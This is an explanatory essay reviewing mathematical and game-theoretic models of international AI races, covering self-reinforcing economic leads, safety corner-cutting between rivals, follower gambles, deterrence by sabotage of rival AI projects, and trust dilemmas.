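Rivals have so far matched each lead in AI hacking within months. But some researchers think a lead could become permanent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Nobody has run such a race to the end, so the evidence comes from mathematical models. These can show when a lead would last and when a follower would take risks, give up or attack, but they can't predict who will win.

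In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) studies an economic counterpart, a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up. Such a lead can start small, and it doesn't necessarily let the leader coerce anyone.

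### A lead that feeds on itself

The model has two blocs and tracks four gaps between them: technology (how good each side's AI is), deployment (how widely its economy uses AI), hardware (the chips, data centres and power that run it) and other capital, such as factories. It measures the gaps in natural logarithms, so 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 1.39 means it has four times as much.

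Suppose the follower learns from the leader, so the technology gap, measured as the log of the ratio between them, decays at a rate of 0.15 a year. With no other feedback, the gap halves every 4.6 years (ln 2 / 0.15). If the leader's AI starts out four times as good as the follower's, it will be twice as good after 4.6 years and 1.4 times as good after 9.2.

The deployment gap also fades, but each gap feeds the other. Wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Write x for the technology gap, z for the deployment gap, and a and b for the rates at which they fade:

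dx/dt = −a·x + β·z

dz/dt = −b·z + ρ·x

β is the strength of learning from use, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use. If a and b are positive, both gaps eventually shrink when a·b > β·ρ and grow when a·b < β·ρ. For example, suppose a and b are both 0.15. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps eventually halve about every 14 years. If β and ρ are both 0.2, the gaps eventually double about every 14 years, even though the follower copies as fast as before.

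A shortage of hardware slows this down, because the leader can't use AI it has no chips to run. But the leader can also spend its extra income on more chips. When hardware limits deployment and investment adjusts quickly, the gaps grow if

β·μ > a·(c − μ)

where c is the rate at which the hardware gap fades and μ is how strongly extra income feeds into hardware. With a = 0.15, c = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the gaps shrink if μ is 0.04 and grow if it is 0.05. That is very roughly the difference between putting 4% and 5% of GDP a year into AI infrastructure.

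The gaps can also grow because AI speeds up AI research. The leader's better models help it build the next ones, which makes *a* negative. This is the "intelligence explosion" that many researchers worry about, and in the model it makes the gaps grow whatever the other rates are. Slow investment in other capital can delay the growth of the income gap, but can't prevent it if the gaps in technology and deployment are already growing.

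### What the 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true rates, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 4,000 races of 20 years each, about 500 for each combination of investment speed (fast or slow) and head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months). During the head start, the leader gets an extra boost in technology, deployment and hardware.

The table shows how many races ended in dominance, meaning that the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's while the gap was still growing. Starting from equal incomes, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio in 20 years.

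| Head start | Dominance with fast investment | Dominance with slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

On average, the gap reached at least 100-fold in about 51% of races. In another 28%, the gap grew but stayed below 100-fold, and the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years. The gap shrank in the remaining 21%, and that share hardly depended on the head start. A longer head start widened gaps that were already growing but didn't reverse the ones that were shrinking.

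These percentages aren't odds for the real world, because they depend on how many of the simulated races had self-improving AI. Sytsma drew the rate of technological self-reinforcement evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight races had it. Those races account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that ended in dominance. By a rough calculation, dominance followed in 78% of races with self-improving AI and 5% of the others. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks there is a 10% chance of self-improving AI would put the chance of dominance at about 13%.

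The top of that range is also speculative, because it assumes that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after others had copied what they could. If the leader kept only a tenth, the top of the range would fall from about 0.5 to 0.2.

Of the 82 cases of dominance without self-improving AI, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware. Sytsma's shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to dominance of about 14.5 years without self-improving AI, compared with 10 years with it.

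### What the follower can do, and when

The simulations test two responses by the follower. Denial restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies. Containment uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. In the main test, the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own.

| Response | Dominance avoided, self-improving AI | Dominance avoided, other cases |
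|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped most against self-improving AI, where strong denial that began early worked about 25% of the time. Without self-improving AI, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, but delay reduced the success rate of weaker denial more.

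*Decisive Economic Advantage* concludes that weaker early action beats stronger late action, but the published figures only partly support this. Against self-improving AI, acting early roughly doubled the success of strong denial, but at a fivefold gap, strong denial worked almost four times as often as weak denial. The figures for the other cases rest on only about 80 races.

The model assumes that AI can replace every worker, each bloc makes a single product, neither bloc has allies, and nobody loses control of an AI system. It also keeps the rates constant for 20 years, although a real follower would probably try harder to copy the leader as it fell further behind. Sytsma notes that allowing for this would make some endlessly growing gaps very large but finite. An appendix shows that the gaps can still grow if AI replaces workers only imperfectly, though the timing would probably change.

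The model also measures income, which is a poor predictor of whether one side can impose its will on the other. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, though it was far more powerful than its opponents. The American war with Iran is a more recent example. In 2020 the American economy was about 1,000 times the size of Afghanistan's, so even a 100-fold income gap doesn't guarantee domination.

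### A close follower makes the leader less careful

The follower in RAND's model never cuts corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the report version of a 2016 journal article, focuses on how much safety teams choose. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

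A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to a rival team, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower has to go below 0.2 to win, which makes winning worth just under 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower does that instead. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more than the 0.3 it would get by losing. The highest safety level the leader can choose without the follower trying to win is therefore the capability gap divided by the enmity, or 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the gap doubled to 0.4, the risk would fall to 20%.

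A close follower is dangerous in this model even though the leader always wins. More teams also increase the risk. When capabilities range from 0 to 1, every team knows all of them, and enmity is at its maximum, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, face a risk of only 50%. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that more openness can also reduce risk, because states may discover that they are far apart in capability and compete less. In its model, races are usually safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except when a small lead makes victory very likely. The model by Armstrong and colleagues is an extreme case of this exception because the best score always wins, so the two papers conflict less than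 they seem to.

### When a follower gambles, waits or gives up

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which the follower can act before it catches up. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker but safer one. Waiting improves its knowledge but gives the rival a chance to win first.

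A simplified version shows why a follower might risk a disaster. Suppose the follower will certainly lose if it waits, and losing is half as bad as a disaster. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a 49% chance of losing without one. If winning scores 0, losing scores −0.5, and a disaster scores −1, the expected score is −0.5 for waiting and −0.11 − 0.49 × 0.5 = −0.355 for deploying, so the follower deploys.

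If the chance of winning were only 5%, the follower's expected loss from deploying would be 0.53, and it would wait. The follower would also wait if losing were only a fifth as bad as a disaster, even with a 40% chance of winning. In the full model, waiting is less bad because the follower may catch up.

A follower is therefore most reckless when it would hate to lose and its immature technology already has a decent chance of working. If it then catches up, it can reach the same performance more safely, and the overall risk may fall. When the follower minds losing only moderately or is far behind, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

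Making a technology safer can also backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity, the follower holds back if the most powerful version has an 18% risk of disaster. If researchers reduce that to 16%, both states deploy it, and the overall risk goes up.

Economists have found a similar effect of distance in contests over patents and innovation. If a prize is worth 100 and the follower would have to spend 120 just to catch up, the follower does better to give up, and the leader then has less reason to hurry. Stafford and colleagues cite earlier studies in which large gaps discourage followers, though their own model leaves out the cost of effort, and so this reason for giving up.

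*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which both firms face the same risk of disaster. In this model, the firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to agree on a slower pace.

The models differ on close races mainly because the follower has different choices in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower can only threaten to overtake the leader, and the threat is stronger when the gap is small. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it can deploy an immature system or wait until it knows more, so a small gap can make it more willing to wait. In contest models, it can save its money by quitting. In RAND's model, it responds at fixed rates unless the simulation includes a policy. Which model fits best depends on whether a follower can win from behind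 and what it gets if it loses.

### Threatening a rival's AI projects

A follower that can't win the race might still be able to stop the leader from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that built a superintelligent AI could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI, and would endanger everyone if it didn't, so its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. If every state expects such sabotage, all should be deterred from bidding for dominance.

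Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the AI superpowers already deter one another, because data centres are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent to rivals. They also want to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to strengthen countries' own chip industries.

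The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear attack is obvious, while a bid for AI dominance may look like ordinary commercial work until late in the project. A rival that waits for proof may therefore act too late, but acting on weak evidence could start a war over a commercial product such as a new chatbot.

Sabotage may also only delay the leader. An attack that sets the leader back six months erases a six-month lead, but a follower that was two years behind is still 18 months behind and now faces retaliation. To catch up, it would have to keep attacking or do much more damage the first time.

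In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already described attacks on AI projects as a danger of racing. A nuclear power might attack if it thought that superintelligence would destroy its ability to retaliate and that it could keep the war limited. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of such an attack will stop the race, whereas Katzke and Futerman worry that a state will race anyway and provoke one. Deterrence works only if leaders believe the threat before a project gets far, and it can fail if just one of them misjudges that threat. As in Powell's account of war, a large and sudden shift in power makes an early attack tempting.

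### Why racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that supporters of a race also make: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and want to survive. But if the advantage is that large, rivals have reason to attack the project. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a few people would hold more power than a democracy could easily check.

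They accept that a state might race without a serious risk of war if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it kept the project secret, or if the race was so close that the rivals thought they could win. The last exception is the opposite of what contest theory suggests, because a company that falls far behind in a contest for profit can leave the market, but a state that expects to lose its independence may attack.

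The disagreement over racing is partly about which game the states are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as based on a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though the paper argues that racing isn't in a state's interest. Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too.

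For example, suppose it is worth 4 to each state if both hold back, 3 to race alone, 2 if both race, and 0 to hold back alone. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, the expected value of holding back is 4q and that of racing is 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. The state should hold back if q is more than two-thirds, and inspections could give it that much confidence. If racing alone were worth 5, racing would be worth more whatever the value of q, so trust by itself wouldn't help.

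Fear of a shared disaster may not be enough to change which game the two sides are playing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would hurt both sides equally, whoever caused it. If each side expects the other to deploy at the same risk anyway, it faces the same risk of disaster whether it goes first or second. The size of the disaster then doesn't affect its decision, which depends only on the benefit of going first. But if one side's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back, the size of the disaster matters again.

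Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could enforce an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful now, since the companies that build the most capable models also sell access to them. Inspectors might be able to count chips, but they would struggle to tell a commercial training run from one intended to achieve dominance.

They also assume that only a sudden jump in ability could give one state a decisive military advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Sytsma's model suggests that gradual progress can also produce a growing gap, at least in income. Mateusz argues that if neither side gains a decisive advantage, the race could end in a stand-off like the Cold War, with both sides worse off than before.

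*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep such a deal without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for winning are high, whether it works depends on how far behind the follower is.

### What a follower's local advantage would change

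These models compare the two sides' overall positions and don't include advantages limited to one place, task or period. The analysis below applies them to such advantages, which the original papers don't do. However, *Decisive Economic Advantage* suggests that China could gain an advantage through large-scale deployment without having the best AI models.

In RAND's equations, a follower can offset the leader's better AI by using AI more widely. The gaps grow in the earlier example, where a and b are 0.15 and β and ρ are 0.2. But if the leader's AI is 1.65 times as good and the follower uses AI 1.65 times as widely, the two effects cancel and both gaps fade. If the follower instead uses AI 1.82 times as widely, it overtakes the leader in technology after about six years. A follower short of chips would struggle to use AI that widely, though. A brief lead in one task would matter much less,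 because it would hardly change either gap.

Control over one essential input could matter more, because an actor that has it could withhold the input from a rival. China's hold on rare earths is one possible example, though cutting off supplies would also hurt its own exporters and might provoke retaliation.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a local advantage can either increase or reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead and enmity is 0.5, so the risk is 20%. If the follower has an advantage in, say, writing code, and this narrows the gap to 0.3, the risk rises to 40%. But if its advantage is a strong home defence, losing the race becomes less frightening. If that lowers enmity to 0.3 and leaves the gap at 0.4, the leader can take full safety precautions. Similarly, the gambling follower in the model by Stafford and colleagues is encouraged to deploy early by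 a better chance of winning with immature technology, and to wait by the prospect of being safer if it loses.

A local advantage can keep a follower in a contest it would otherwise quit. If the main prize is worth 100, the follower has a 20% chance of winning it, and competing costs 30, the follower expects to lose 10 and should quit. If competing also earns it 15 from a protected home market, whether or not it wins the main prize, it expects to gain 5 and stays in. Chinese AI developers may be in a similar position, which would help explain why the leading ones keep competing without catching up.

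A follower can deter the leader without good AI of its own if it has a reliable way to damage the leader's. Spies inside a laboratory or missiles within range of a data centre might be enough. This ability gives a weak state influence over the race, but it also gives the leader a reason to hide its projects, move them or attack first.
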